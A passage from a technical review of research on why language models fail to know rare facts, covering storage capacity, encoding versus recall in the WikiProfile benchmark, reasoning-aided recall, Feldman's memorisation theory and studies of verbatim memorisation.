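If a set of facts is just below the threshold, small changes to the training data should have large effects. Gu and colleagues tested two such changes. In the first, they deleted some of the facts at random and repeated the rest more often, keeping the set's share of the text the same. With all 1.28 million biographies, a 410-million-parameter model scored near zero even when biographies made up 30 per cent of its training text, a share that had already harmed its general performance. With a quarter of the biographies, the model scored 23.5 per cent on the full set, which means it had learned about 94 per cent of the facts that were kept. With 56 per cent of the biographies, it scored 39.8 per cent, having learned about 71 per cent of the facts that were kept. Its general performance did not suffer unacceptably in either case. With 62.5 per cent of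 the biographies, accuracy fell back to near zero.

The second change is to state the facts more briefly. The researchers added short entries to real Wikipedia biographies, giving only a name, birth date and occupation. Entries amounting to 10 per cent of the biographies' tokens roughly doubled how often each fact appeared and quadrupled the number of facts learned. At 30 per cent, the frequency tripled and the model learned 20 times as many facts. Deleting half of the same biographies quadrupled the number of facts learned.

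Both methods follow from the knapsack argument, but they also show the model each remaining fact more often and at shorter intervals. Their success is therefore good evidence that a threshold exists, but weaker evidence about what causes it.

Ordinary training also fails to make full use of a model's capacity. *Cram Less to Fit More* (Ye, Feldman and Talwar, 2026) studies models whose training facts contain more information than the weights can hold. These models learn fewer facts than would fit, and the shortfall is greater when some facts appear much more often than others. The paper's remedy is to use the training loss to choose which facts to keep. A model limited only by capacity would learn as many facts as fit, so training must account for some of the facts these models fail to learn.

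The storage limit may also matter much less for the largest models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that models had failed to encode 85 per cent of the tested facts at one billion parameters and 23 per cent at 27 billion, while frontier models had failed to encode only 2 to 5 per cent. Frontier models may still lack room for facts much rarer than those tested.

### A different kind of lossy compression

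Conklin and colleagues describe training as lossy compression too, but what they measured is not the loss of facts from the weights. They studied the vectors a model computes as it reads, and compared what these reveal about the text so far (complexity) with what they reveal about the text to come (expressivity). According to the theory they use, known as the information bottleneck, the best representation minimises

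complexity − β × expressivity

where β sets how much extra complexity a gain in expressivity is worth. A well-compressed representation discards whatever doesn't help with prediction. After reading "Dante was born in" or "Dante came into the world in", for instance, a model might compute nearly the same vector. It would have lost the exact wording, while its weights could still supply "Florence".

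Conklin and colleagues made the estimates by running 10,000 samples of web text through each model, scaling the vectors to the same length and recording how they were spread across a set of random directions. The 7-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter OLMo2 models went through the same late phase of compression, but the one-billion-parameter model did not. If a shortage of storage caused this kind of compression, the smallest model should have compressed the most, because it had the least room.

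Across 47 open models, those that compressed more, as measured by the ratio of expressivity to complexity, also tended to have higher average scores on six benchmarks (a correlation of 0.52). The link held for tests of factual knowledge, so it gives no reason to think that models discard rare facts, such as a little-known person's birthplace, when they compress.

### The objection that a model is not a compressed copy

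The comparison with compressed files has become an issue in copyright disputes. At a 2025 hearing in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit brought by authors, the plaintiffs argued that training compresses expressive content into a model and so does not transform it. In *The Fallacy of Compression*, an extract from a law journal article, Sag calls this use of the word "compression" "technically accurate" but "thoroughly misleading". He accepts that models learn compact representations of their data, but says that "learning" or "abstraction" would describe the process equally well.

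Sag's first reason is that an MP3 reconstructs something that sounds almost the same as the original recording, so people treat the two as equivalent. A language model contains no such reconstruction of most of its training text. The worked example supports this point, since two billion bits is only 1/40,000 of a ten-terabyte corpus. But a model with that capacity might still contain some passages word for word.

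His second reason is that MP3 encoders, like JPEG, apply the same rules to every file, whereas language models memorise unevenly. Multiple copies of a work make memorisation more likely, and the timing of exposure can matter, but Sag argues that beyond these generalities nobody can predict which works a model will retain word for word. Showing that a model has memorised one book therefore doesn't show that it has memorised the others.

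These are good objections to treating a model as an archive of its training data, and they also count against any version of the compression account that expects all rare content to blur evenly. But the capacity argument doesn't require the model to be able to reconstruct its sources, and it predicts uneven retention, in which the model keeps frequent content and loses rare content.

Sag's point about unpredictability still limits the argument. He writes about verbatim memorisation of whole works, but it is also hard to predict whether a model will know an individual fact, because models learn and forget facts irregularly, as *LMEnt* showed. A frequency threshold can indicate roughly what share of a group of similar facts a model will know, but it is a poor guide to whether the model knows when a particular village was founded.

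## The view that rare facts are stored but hard to recall

A model that answers a question wrongly may still have the fact stored in its weights. It may be able to complete the training sentence that stated the fact, yet fail to answer a question about it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon and colleagues, Google Research, February 2026) makes the most detailed case that this happens often, and most often with rare facts.

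### How WikiProfile separates storage from recall

The researchers built WikiProfile, a benchmark of 2,150 facts taken from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages. One of the passages describes the Scottish band Love and Money. It gives the year and city in which the band formed, names three founders who had played in a group called Friends Again, and then names the bassist who joined them, Bobby Paterson. Each fact comes with ten questions:

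- Two test whether the model has encoded the fact. In one, the model continues the passage from the point just before Paterson's name. In the other, a direct question replaces the unfinished sentence, but the rest of the passage stays.
- Four test recall without the passage. Two ask for the bassist, in different wordings, and two ask for the band.
- Four are multiple-choice versions of the recall questions and test recognition.

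Thirteen models answered every question eight times, both with and without thinking (writing out intermediate steps before the answer). A model passes a question if more than half of its gradable answers are right. It counts as having encoded a fact if it passes either of the two encoding tasks, and as knowing the fact only if it passes all four recall questions. The encoding tasks always ran without thinking, because a model that thinks first might work out the answer from other facts.

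### What the models stored and what they could recall

Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 98 per cent of the facts, but when it answered without thinking, it failed to recall 26 per cent of all the facts despite having encoded them. For GPT-5, the figures were 95 and 34 per cent.

Calderon and colleagues then compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of the pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 94.5 per cent of the facts from unpopular pages and 99.5 per cent of those from popular ones, a gap of 5 percentage points. Of the facts it had encoded, it could directly recall 63.3 per cent of those from unpopular pages and 84.6 per cent of those from popular ones, a gap of 21 points. The recall gap was much larger than the encoding gap in ten of the 13 models. The exceptions were the three smallest models in Google's Gemma3 family, which had often failed to encode the facts.

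| Model | Not encoded (%) | Encoded, never recalled (%) | Recalled only with thinking (%) | Recalled directly (%) | Direct recall as a share of encoded facts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3, 1 billion parameters | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 6 |
| Gemma3, 4 billion | 56.7 | 28.9 | 3.6 | 10.4 | 24 |
| Gemma3, 12 billion | 35.3 | 32.8 | 7.4 | 23.6 | 37 |
| Gemma3, 27 billion | 23.1 | 31.6 | 8.6 | 36.2 | 47 |
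| Gemini-3-Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 14.9 | 72.2 | 74 |

The larger Gemma3 models were much better at recalling what they had stored. Direct recall rose with model size from 6 to 47 per cent of encoded facts. The researchers nonetheless conclude from the Gemma3 results that a larger model stores more but doesn't necessarily get better at recalling it. The number of facts encoded but never recalled does rise with size before levelling off, but larger models have also encoded far more facts that they could fail to recall.

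If storage and recall improve together, both may depend on how strongly the weights encode a fact. A model might be able to use a weakly encoded fact to complete a passage full of cues, but not to answer a question without them. Rare facts would then be hard to recall because the model had seen them too few times to encode them strongly. In that case, the recall view would describe a symptom of weak learning and would not compete with the dilution argument.

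### How far the scoring widens the gap

Calderon and colleagues defend their two pass rules by arguing that one success is enough to show that a fact is in the weights, while real knowledge should hold when the wording or direction changes. These definitions are reasonable, but they make it hard to compare the gap in encoding with the gap in recall.

Suppose a model's answers to the four recall questions were independent. If it passed each question 96 per cent of the time for popular facts and 89 per cent of the time for rare ones, it would pass all four for 85 per cent of popular facts and 63 per cent of rare ones (0.96⁴ and 0.89⁴). These figures almost exactly match Gemini-3-Pro's results. Requiring a pass on all four questions would thus turn a 7-point difference per question into a 22-point difference overall. The encoding rule, which requires a pass on only one of two tasks, would shrink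 the difference. If the two tasks were independent, a model that passed at least one of them for 99.5 per cent of popular facts and 94.5 per cent of rare ones would pass each task about 93 and 77 per cent of the time, so a 16-point difference per task would become a 5-point difference overall.

Answers about the same fact are correlated, so these figures don't estimate the true differences. GPT-5's results give some idea of how strong the correlation is. Among the facts it had encoded, GPT-5 passed both questions in the direct order (asking for the bassist) for 82.9 per cent, and both in the reverse order (asking for the band) for 74 per cent. It would have passed all four questions for 61 per cent if the two orders were independent, and for 74 per cent if they were as closely linked as possible. It actually passed all four for about 65 per cent, which is closer to independence.

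Two wordings of the same question probably agree much more often. If they always agreed and the two orders were independent, Gemini-3-Pro's success rate for each order would be about 92 per cent on popular facts and 80 per cent on rare ones. The recall gap would then be 12 points instead of 21. That would still exceed the encoding gap if the two encoding tasks, which share a passage, also mostly agree.

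The researchers also checked other choices in their method. Frontier models still encoded nearly all the facts when the pass mark rose from 50 to 99 per cent of answers, and a second automated grader agreed with the first on 98.2 per cent of a sample. They found no significant effect of wording in 104 comparisons. These checks make it unlikely that lenient marking produced the high encoding rates, but they don't remove the difference between passing one task of two and passing four questions of four.

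### Clues in the passage, and how rare the facts are

The passages average 116 words and contain much that the recall questions leave out. When a model is asked to complete the Love and Money passage, the input includes the names of the other three founders, any of which might help it recall Paterson. The test is meant to provide such cues, but a passage can also help a model guess an answer it never stored.

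To prevent guessing, the researchers instructed the model that selected the facts to reject any answer that the preceding text made obvious, such as "South Africa" after a statement that an airline is based in Johannesburg. Further checks removed almost two thirds of the candidates. The smallest Gemma3 model had the same passages and still failed to supply 85 per cent of the answers, which is some evidence that the passages did not give them away. But a frontier model draws better inferences from a passage, so some of its correct answers may be guesses. Testing it on passages about events after the end of its training data would show how often it can guess correctly.

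The facts may also be less rare than the comparison suggests. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that models had probably encoded, so that even small models would give measurable results, and each question had to have a single answer that a web search could confirm. They ranked Wikipedia pages by visits between February 2023 and June 2025, but developers tend to favour Wikipedia in training data however few people read a given page, and other websites copy it. A fact on a seldom-visited page may therefore have appeared many times in training.

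The researchers acknowledge that Wikipedia covers relatively prominent facts, and they expect a more direct measure of frequency than page views to strengthen the trends they found. That may be true of recall, but such a measure should also widen the gap in encoding, because some of the facts would then be ones the model saw only once or twice. WikiProfile is good evidence that models fail to recall many moderately rare facts they have stored, but it has little bearing on a founding date that appears in one document. Even the largest models lack some facts rarer than those in the benchmark.

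### Facts stated in only one direction

Recall also depends on the order in which a text presents a fact. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 and Llama-1 on invented statements such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". The models then failed to answer the question "Who composed *Abyssal Melodies*?" When the statement was in the prompt instead of the training data, models could easily deduce the reverse, so the failure lies in what training stores or how the model retrieves it.

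The reversal curse should affect rare facts most. A common fact appears in web text many times and in both orders, so a model can learn each order separately, but a rare fact may appear only once, in one order. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue that the problem persists in models trained on trillions of tokens because of Zipf's law.

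In WikiProfile, 12 of the 13 models recalled fewer facts when the question reversed the order of the passage. This disadvantage disappeared with multiple-choice questions, and nine models did better on the reverse questions than on the direct ones. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have stored the link in both directions but fail to recall it in one. To check whether their focus on encoded facts had caused the pattern, they repeated the analysis on all facts and separately for each type of answer, and got the same result.

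However, the multiple-choice result has a simpler explanation. When "Love and Money" is among the options, the model can go from the band to Paterson, which is the link it learned, and match his name to the one in the question. It doesn't need a link from Paterson to the band. If this explanation is right, that reverse link may be absent from the weights, and a model that saw a rare fact once would have stored only half of what a reader would learn from the same sentence.

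Recognition is also generally an easier test than recall. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes small models that hardly ever produced the right answer to questions about books' authors or companies' founders, but still tended to give it a higher probability than a random alternative. This slight preference requires much less information than producing a name.

*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) presents evidence that models store the same fact separately for different kinds of task. If so, a model might store a fact in a form it can use to complete a passage but not in one it can use to answer a question. It would then be misleading to call a wrong answer a recall failure, because the model would never have stored what the question requires.

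### Right answers that models never produce

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can look for stored facts without relying on a passage. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) did this for three open models with seven to nine billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. They asked about 1,700 hard-to-guess facts, namely people's spouses, products' manufacturers, musicians' record labels and books' authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it was missing.

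Their measure of knowledge is the share of pairs, each made up of a correct and an incorrect answer, in which a scoring method ranks the correct one higher:

K = pairs with the correct answer ranked higher / all pairs

The researchers compared methods that use only the model's output probabilities with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal representation whether an answer is correct. They say the model has hidden knowledge if the probe achieves a higher K.

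One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its designation with a BMW engine. The candidates were two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. Gemma's output probabilities put "BMW" far ahead and ranked the correct answer higher in only three pairs. Gemma ranked five pairs correctly when asked to judge whether each answer was true, and the probe ranked all eight correctly.

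Averaged over the three models, K was 40 per cent higher with the probe than with the best output-based method, ranging from 14 per cent higher for Llama to 57 per cent higher for Gemma. For 56 per cent of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was correct. For 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never produced it in those samples.

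These cases are hard to explain if the fact is missing from the model, because the researchers had trained the probe on other facts and it could not have learned the answers itself. But the probe picked out the right answer for only about one in six of the questions that the models never answered correctly in 1,000 attempts. For the rest, the experiment found no complete knowledge to recall, although a better probe might find some. Using the probe to choose the best of the sampled answers raised average accuracy only from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent.

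### Why thinking helps with simple questions

Reasoning greatly improved recall in WikiProfile, even though a question such as who played bass in a band has no steps to work through. This suggests that a model can store a fact and still have trouble recalling it. Models trained to think recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with at most about 20 per cent of the facts they had not encoded. For Gemini-3-Pro, thinking raised recall by 20 points on facts from unpopular pages and by 11 points on facts from popular ones, which narrowed the gap between them from 21 points to 12.5.

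Calderon and colleagues consider two other explanations for the gains from thinking. Thinking might make the answers more varied, so that one of the eight attempts is more likely to be right by luck. This may account for the gains of the 4-, 12- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma3 models, which weren't trained to think and became less consistent when prompted to reason. But the models trained to think gave right answers more consistently. A model might also infer the answer from related facts. The researchers can't exclude this, but consider it less likely because each question concerns a single link.

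In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) compared the same models with reasoning switched on and off, so the weights were identical in both conditions. Reasoning increased the share of questions for which at least one of up to 100 sampled answers was right, and in some cases nearly doubled it. Reasoning helped as much with simple questions as with those that require several steps.

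One experiment replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6 per cent without reasoning to 26.2 per cent on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7 to 55.4 per cent on EntityQuestions, a set of questions built from Wikidata. A single copy of the phrase helped less, so the extra computation must have contributed. On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit increased with the length of the filler up to about 2,000 tokens, then declined. Since the filler contains no information about the question, whatever produced the additional correct answers was already in the weights.

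The content of the reasoning also matters. The researchers collected the facts the model mentioned while reasoning, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and gave the model the rest as a list with reasoning turned off. The list helped much more than filler of similar length. For example, with reasoning off, the model failed to name the tenth king of Nepal on its own but succeeded when given a list of the first nine.

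This kind of recall is less reliable when the model's reasoning includes a false fact. On EntityQuestions, 71.1 per cent of answers were right when every fact in the reasoning was correct, and 32.2 per cent when at least one was false. Part of this difference arises because hard questions produce more errors in both the reasoning and the answer, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared answers to the same question. Obscure subjects may be harder to recall this way, because a model has fewer related facts to recall about a village than about a line of kings, and those it does produce are more likely to be false.

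### Supplying the first word, and training models to recall

A much smaller hint than a passage can also help a model produce the correct answer. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. On English questions whose answers had at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. For all but the three weakest models, the share was 40 to 50 per cent, regardless of size.

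The answer's first token is itself a clue, since someone who knows that an Olympic host city starts with "P" might guess Paris. To measure this effect, the researchers paired questions with the same type of answer and tested each question with the first token of its own answer and with that of its partner's. They chose pairs for which the model had assigned the two tokens similar probabilities, and used only questions for which the correct token was not among the model's top candidates. The four models tested continued the correct token more confidently than the partner's in 60 to 67 per cent of cases, against 50 by chance. The models therefore had some information about the answer beyond its type, but the modest margin suggests that part of the original improvement came from the clue.

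Another way to test this view is to train a model further without teaching it the facts being tested. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train three models with seven or eight billion parameters, rewarding correct answers given without any reasoning. They removed every test question that concerned a fact in the training questions. Llama's accuracy still rose from 30 to 46 per cent on Natural Questions and from 24 to 31 per cent on PopQA. Before the training, the models could usually produce the newly correct answers within 256 attempts, so the training had mostly made existing answers more likely.

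The PopQA result is less clear evidence of better recall, because some PopQA answers are easy to guess. Ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers raised Llama's accuracy on PopQA to 30 per cent, though it hardly helped on the other sets. Both methods may have improved the models' guesses as well as their recall.

The training helped more with questions that the model had sometimes answered correctly before. It corrected about 52 per cent of errors where the right answer had appeared in 9 to 16 of 128 earlier attempts, but only 6 to 13 per cent of those where it had never appeared. On SimpleQA, the three models started at 4 to 5 per cent, and none improved by as much as one point. Difficulty with recall can't be ruled out there, but neither the models' answers nor their response to training suggests that they had stored most of the facts.

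## The view that good models must memorise rare examples

On the capacity account, a model with limited room does best to leave out rare facts. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that a learner without such a limit does best to memorise rare examples, including some that look like mistakes. He wanted to explain why image classifiers often fit 95 to 100 per cent of their training examples while classifying only 50 to 80 per cent of new ones correctly. They can even learn randomly assigned labels for most of a large image collection. The most accurate networks fit every odd example, although classical theory treats this as an error because the learner takes in noise along with the patterns.

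### Why a single example can matter

Feldman observes that a class such as "bird" is a mixture of many subpopulations, for instance different species photographed from different angles. Their frequencies have a long tail, so a training set of n examples contains many subpopulations only once. Some of these, which Feldman calls atypical, have a true frequency of about 1/n and will turn up again among new examples. Others, which he calls outliers, are so much rarer that they will probably never appear again.

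If the learner can't infer an example's label from the rest of its data, it has to memorise the label. This raises accuracy by about 1/n if the example comes from an atypical subpopulation, but gains almost nothing if it is an outlier. The learner can't tell these cases apart from a single example, so it can be sure of covering the atypical subpopulations only if it memorises every example that occurs once, including outliers. The same reasoning applies to examples whose labels may be wrong, as long as the given label is more likely to be right than any other.

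### The theorem, with numbers

In the basic version of the model there are N points, each standing for a subpopulation. Each point gets a frequency drawn at random from a known list and rescaled so that all the frequencies add up to 1. The learner sees n labelled examples but doesn't know which point has which frequency. Feldman proves that for any learner

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × expected number of once-seen points labelled wrongly

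The lowest achievable error is that of the best possible learner with the same data, which still has to guess about points it has never seen. The quantity τ₁ is the average true frequency of a point that occurred exactly once:

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)]

Here α is the frequency of a randomly chosen point. A point with frequency α occurs exactly once among n examples with probability nα(1 − α)^(n−1), and the formula averages α using these probabilities as weights. In this model, labels carry no information about frequencies, so each wrong label on a once-seen point adds τ₁ to the expected error. The full theorem has similar terms for points seen twice, three times and so on.

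One of Feldman's examples has only two frequencies, which keeps the arithmetic simple. With 1,000 training examples, it works out as follows:

| | Atypical points | Outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of points | 500 | 500,000 |
| Frequency of each | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Points expected to occur exactly once in training | 184 | 500 |
| Share of new examples that come from these once-seen points (%) | 18.4 | 0.05 |

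About 684 points appear exactly once in the training data. Together they make up 18.45 per cent of new examples, so τ₁ is about 0.00027. If there are two equally likely labels and the learner guesses instead of memorising, it gets about 342 of these points wrong, which raises its error by 342 × 0.00027, or about 9 percentage points. The lowest achievable error is about 34 per cent, because 68 per cent of new examples come from points that never occurred in training, and guessing gets half of those wrong. Nearly all the benefit of memorising comes from the 184 atypical points, but skipping the 500 outliers would require the points' frequencies.

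In Feldman's example of a Zipf distribution with 50,000 points and 50,000 examples, about 17 per cent of the examples occur only once, and τ₁ is 0.47/n. If there are ten equally likely labels, a learner that guesses their labels is wrong nine times in ten. Guessing therefore adds about 7 percentage points (0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9) to the lowest achievable error, which is about 15 per cent.

The penalty depends on having enough points with frequencies near 1/n. If every point were either much more common or much rarer than that, all the once-seen examples would be outliers, and ignoring them would carry almost no penalty. This is probably not true of facts in web text, whose frequencies seem to decline gradually.

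### From classifiers to language models

Real photographs almost never recur exactly, so fitting one helps only if the prediction carries over to similar photographs. Feldman assumes that it does to some degree, and the penalty for not memorising is proportional to that degree. He proves the assumption for certain linear classifiers and argues that it probably holds for neural networks.

Later experiments support the theory. Some removed memorised images from training sets. Others tested the theory on language tasks, the first being *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022). However, according to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), it is unclear how far the theoretical case for memorisation extends to more typical datasets.

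The theorem describes what a learner must do to be accurate, but it doesn't predict what a particular model will do. It compares learners with the best possible one, which can fit any example. The classifiers that prompted the theory also go through their training data many times, whereas a language model may see a document once, and the theorem doesn't imply that one exposure is enough. Classifiers also have less to memorise, since a choice among ten labels takes 3.3 bits, while the earlier storage examples assumed 50 bits for a fact.

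Feldman calculates how much the error rises when a learner can't memorise fully, for instance because of compression or privacy protection. In one case, with ten labels, 5,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, the lowest achievable error is 1.8 per cent. If training on an example can raise the chance of labelling it correctly by at most one half, the error rises by 1.5 percentage points. With only 10,000 examples, the lowest achievable error is 11.3 per cent, and the same limit adds 3.5 points.

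The formula is also consistent with the capacity account of what a limited model should drop. In the example with two frequencies, a point that occurred twice has an average frequency of about 0.001, nearly four times τ₁, because outliers almost never occur twice. A model without room for everything would therefore lose the least accuracy by dropping the points it saw only once. Feldman's argument is thus compatible with a frequency threshold, though it implies that having one makes a model less accurate.

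### Combining rare things

In Feldman's model, memorising an example helps only with new examples from the same subpopulation. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2026) argue in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* that a model that has memorised two rare things separately may also be able to handle them together, even if its training data never combined them. Similarly, a language model that had memorised the founding dates of two obscure villages could work out which is older, even if no document compares them.

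The theory uses a linear model in which each example contains a few features out of a very large number. The correct output is the sum of fixed values for those features, plus some noise. Suppose a rare feature occurs once, alongside common features whose values the model has learned from many other examples. If the output is 7 and the common features account for 5, a model that fits the example exactly assigns the remaining 2 to the rare feature. It can then use that value in any other example that contains the feature.

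Zhou and colleagues prove that, without noise, a model that fits its training data recovers the values of nearly all the rare features it has seen. With noise of variance σ², combining t rare features that each occurred once adds an error of at most roughly σ²t. The proof requires most training examples to contain at most one rare feature. If two rare features occur only together, the training data doesn't determine how much each contributes to the output.

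They also trained small networks to add up the values of three pictures. Most pictures were handwritten digits, but ten were characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwriting in many alphabets. Each character had an assigned value from 0 to 9 and appeared in only one training example. Each test example contained two of the characters. A network that processed the pictures separately and added the results had a test loss of 0.18. Strong weight decay, which kept the network from fully memorising its training data, raised the test loss to 2.87, though the training loss rose only from 0.0004 to 0.0245. A network that processed the three pictures as a single image had a test loss of about 23 with or without strong weight decay, so memorisation was of little use to a network that couldn't combine what it had memorised.

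The test reused the exact pictures from training, so the network didn't have to recognise a character in new handwriting. Reaching such a low training loss also usually takes many passes through the data, so the network probably saw each character many times. The researchers note that memorisation can also hurt, for example when a rare feature is mislabelled or happens to coincide with something irrelevant.

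### Verbatim memorisation grows with repetition

Feldman, and Zhou and colleagues, explain why a good model would benefit from memorising rare examples. But researchers looking for memorised text in language models mostly find text that occurred many times in the training data. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) prompted GPT-Neo models with passages from their training data and counted the text as memorised only if the model reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly.

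The share of memorised passages rose roughly with the logarithms of model size, the number of copies in the training data and prompt length. In a sample that deliberately included many repeated passages, a tenfold increase in model size raised this share by 19 percentage points. The model with six billion parameters completed 33 per cent of passages after a prompt of 50 tokens and 65 per cent after one of 450. A model can therefore fail to reproduce memorised text when the prompt is short, just as it can fail to recall a stored fact when asked a bare question.

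Some of these completions were good predictions rather than memories. GPT-2, which had trained on different data, completed about 6 per cent of the same passages, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40 per cent. GPT-Neo models rarely reproduced text that occurred only a few times, and the rare passages that the largest one reproduced tended to be easy to complete. T5 models, another family, memorised passages with about 140 copies more often than passages with slightly more copies, because many of those with about 140 copies were mostly blank space.

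Exact matching is also a strict test. If a model had an independent 95 per cent chance of getting each token right, it would get 50 in a row right only 8 per cent of the time. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) notes that a model can give the true continuation a high probability without producing it, so recent studies also measure that probability.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of repetition from how easy a text is to predict by choosing at random how often each text appeared. They trained models with one and eight billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens, and inserted book passages, biographies and test questions up to 256 times each. The larger models needed fewer copies to memorise a text. In the eight-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus, four copies of a Wikipedia passage measurably lowered the loss on that passage,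 but exact reproduction began to appear only at 16 copies.

Models memorised a text less well when the same number of copies was spread through the larger corpus, where the copies were about five times as far apart. This fits the view that other updates overwrite a text between its exposures. *LongTail-Swap* found the opposite for rare words, perhaps because the broader knowledge gained from a larger corpus helps with rare words but helps little with the exact wording of an unrelated passage. Models that saw the inserted texts only in the first quarter of training had not memorised them by the end, as the forgetting curves would predict.

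Models need more repetition to memorise longer passages. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025), a one-billion-parameter model needed about 64 exposures to a passage before it could recall much of the 500 tokens that followed the prompt, and larger models needed fewer. Models with one and three billion parameters recalled the most text after short prompts of about 50 tokens, contrary to Carlini and colleagues' result.

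Counterfactual memorisation gives more weight to unusual text, but Carlini and colleagues point out that measuring it directly can mean training hundreds or thousands of models. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) compares just two, one trained on certain computer code and a reference model that was not. Given the start of a set of Python functions, the trained model, OLMo-3-32B, reproduced 1.6 per cent of them almost word for word, and the reference model reproduced 1.2 per cent. For about 0.5 per cent of all functions, only the trained model did so, and this figure ranged from 0.3 to 1.0 per cent across the tests. Counterfactual memorisation of code therefore does occur but is uncommon, and tests without a reference model overstate it.

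### Text that a model saw once

In the models that Wei and colleagues trained on 100 billion tokens, even one copy of a test question and its answer raised accuracy on PopQA and on two multiple-choice tests of everyday reasoning. The gain was mostly confined to the inserted questions, and the models hardly improved at the task itself. On another test, training on items in one format lowered accuracy on the same items in a different format.

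Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) make stronger claims about single exposures in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*. They tracked complex text that occurred once in the training data of Pythia-1B and Amber-7B, two open models whose developers publish their data and checkpoints. Text counted as complex if a standard compression program could not shorten it by more than a fifth. They gave each model 32 tokens and counted the edits needed to turn its continuation into the actual next 64 tokens.

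The models never memorised most of these sequences. For the rest, the number of edits rose and fell between checkpoints with no overall trend, so the models did not steadily forget them. Some sequences that needed more than 50 edits at one checkpoint needed fewer than ten within the next 10,000 training steps, without any new exposure. The researchers could recover these sequences at the earlier checkpoint by adding slight random noise to the weights and taking the best of 200 attempts, but not by sampling 200 answers from the unaltered model. Adding noise did not produce sequences that the model had not memorised or had not yet seen.

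Duan and colleagues conclude that the weights held these sequences all along and that later training only hid them at times. The models may instead have been reconstructing familiar patterns. The paper's examples include an automatic message from an Ubuntu help channel and a blog's legal disclaimer, both kinds of text that appear on the web in many versions. The researchers removed sequences that shared 30 or more consecutive tokens with other training text, but shorter overlaps could remain. The comparison with unseen sequences doesn't rule out this explanation either, because the researchers chose hidden sequences that the model had completed at some checkpoint and did not select the unseen ones in that way.

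*Position* (2026), which argues that AI researchers should study how training unfolds, is similarly sceptical. It cites controlled experiments in which models needed considerable repetition to memorise text verbatim, and describes many apparent cases of memorisation after one exposure as reconstructions of templates or frequent patterns.

### Why some rare text lasts

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, looked for the reason that some text needs many copies and some does not. They studied Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and for each part of an update to the weights they calculated the effect on a sequence's loss:

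change in loss = −(sensitivity × size of update × alignment)

Sensitivity is how strongly the loss reacts to changes in the weights. Alignment is 1 if the update moves the weights in the direction that lowers the sequence's loss fastest, 0 if it moves them in an unrelated direction and −1 if it moves them in the opposite one. The researchers compared 32 memorised sequences that occurred more than five times in the training data, 32 that occurred at most five times, and the same numbers of sequences the models had not memorised. The results for the one-billion-parameter model, over most of training, were:

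| Sequences | Alignment with the sequence's own update | Alignment with updates from other text |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised, more than five copies | 0.3 to 0.4 | Negative, and increasingly so |
| Memorised, at most five copies | About 0.25 | Near zero |
| Not memorised | About 0.18 | Near zero |

Training on other text kept erasing what the model had learned from frequently repeated sequences, so it needed the extra copies to relearn them. The other text hardly affected rare memorised sequences, which could last without repetition. These opposing effects were weaker in larger models, which fits the evidence that larger models forget less.

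However, other text hardly opposed the unmemorised sequences either. A lack of opposition may let a trace last, but it doesn't explain why the model formed a strong enough trace. The table suggests the strength of the trace depended more on how effectively a sequence's own update lowered its loss.

Predictability may also have played a part. By step 1,000, less than 1 per cent of the way through training, the loss on the rare memorised sequences had already begun to diverge from the loss on the unmemorised ones. If a sequence's five copies fall at random points in training, the chance that even one has appeared by then is below 5 per cent. Most of that early difference must therefore come from other text that resembled the memorised sequences. The measurements are also limited because Eichin and colleagues simulated the updates at saved checkpoints instead of following the real ones, and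 had to leave out the part of each update that carries over from earlier steps.

### What this means for the gradient argument

Models seem to memorise rare text best when it begins with a distinctive cue, such as a test question that appears almost nowhere else. The model can then associate the answer with a combination of words that other text seldom uses. It also helps if the cue rarely has a different continuation elsewhere in the corpus, because later updates are then less likely to lower the answer's probability. A small, nearly fixed number of documents can change how models of very different sizes behave.

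Surprising text gives a stronger training signal, but a long passage full of surprises gives the model many separate things to learn, and one wrong token prevents an exact match. This may be why the rare passages that models recite tend to be predictable, even though a model can learn a short, surprising answer from very few exposures.

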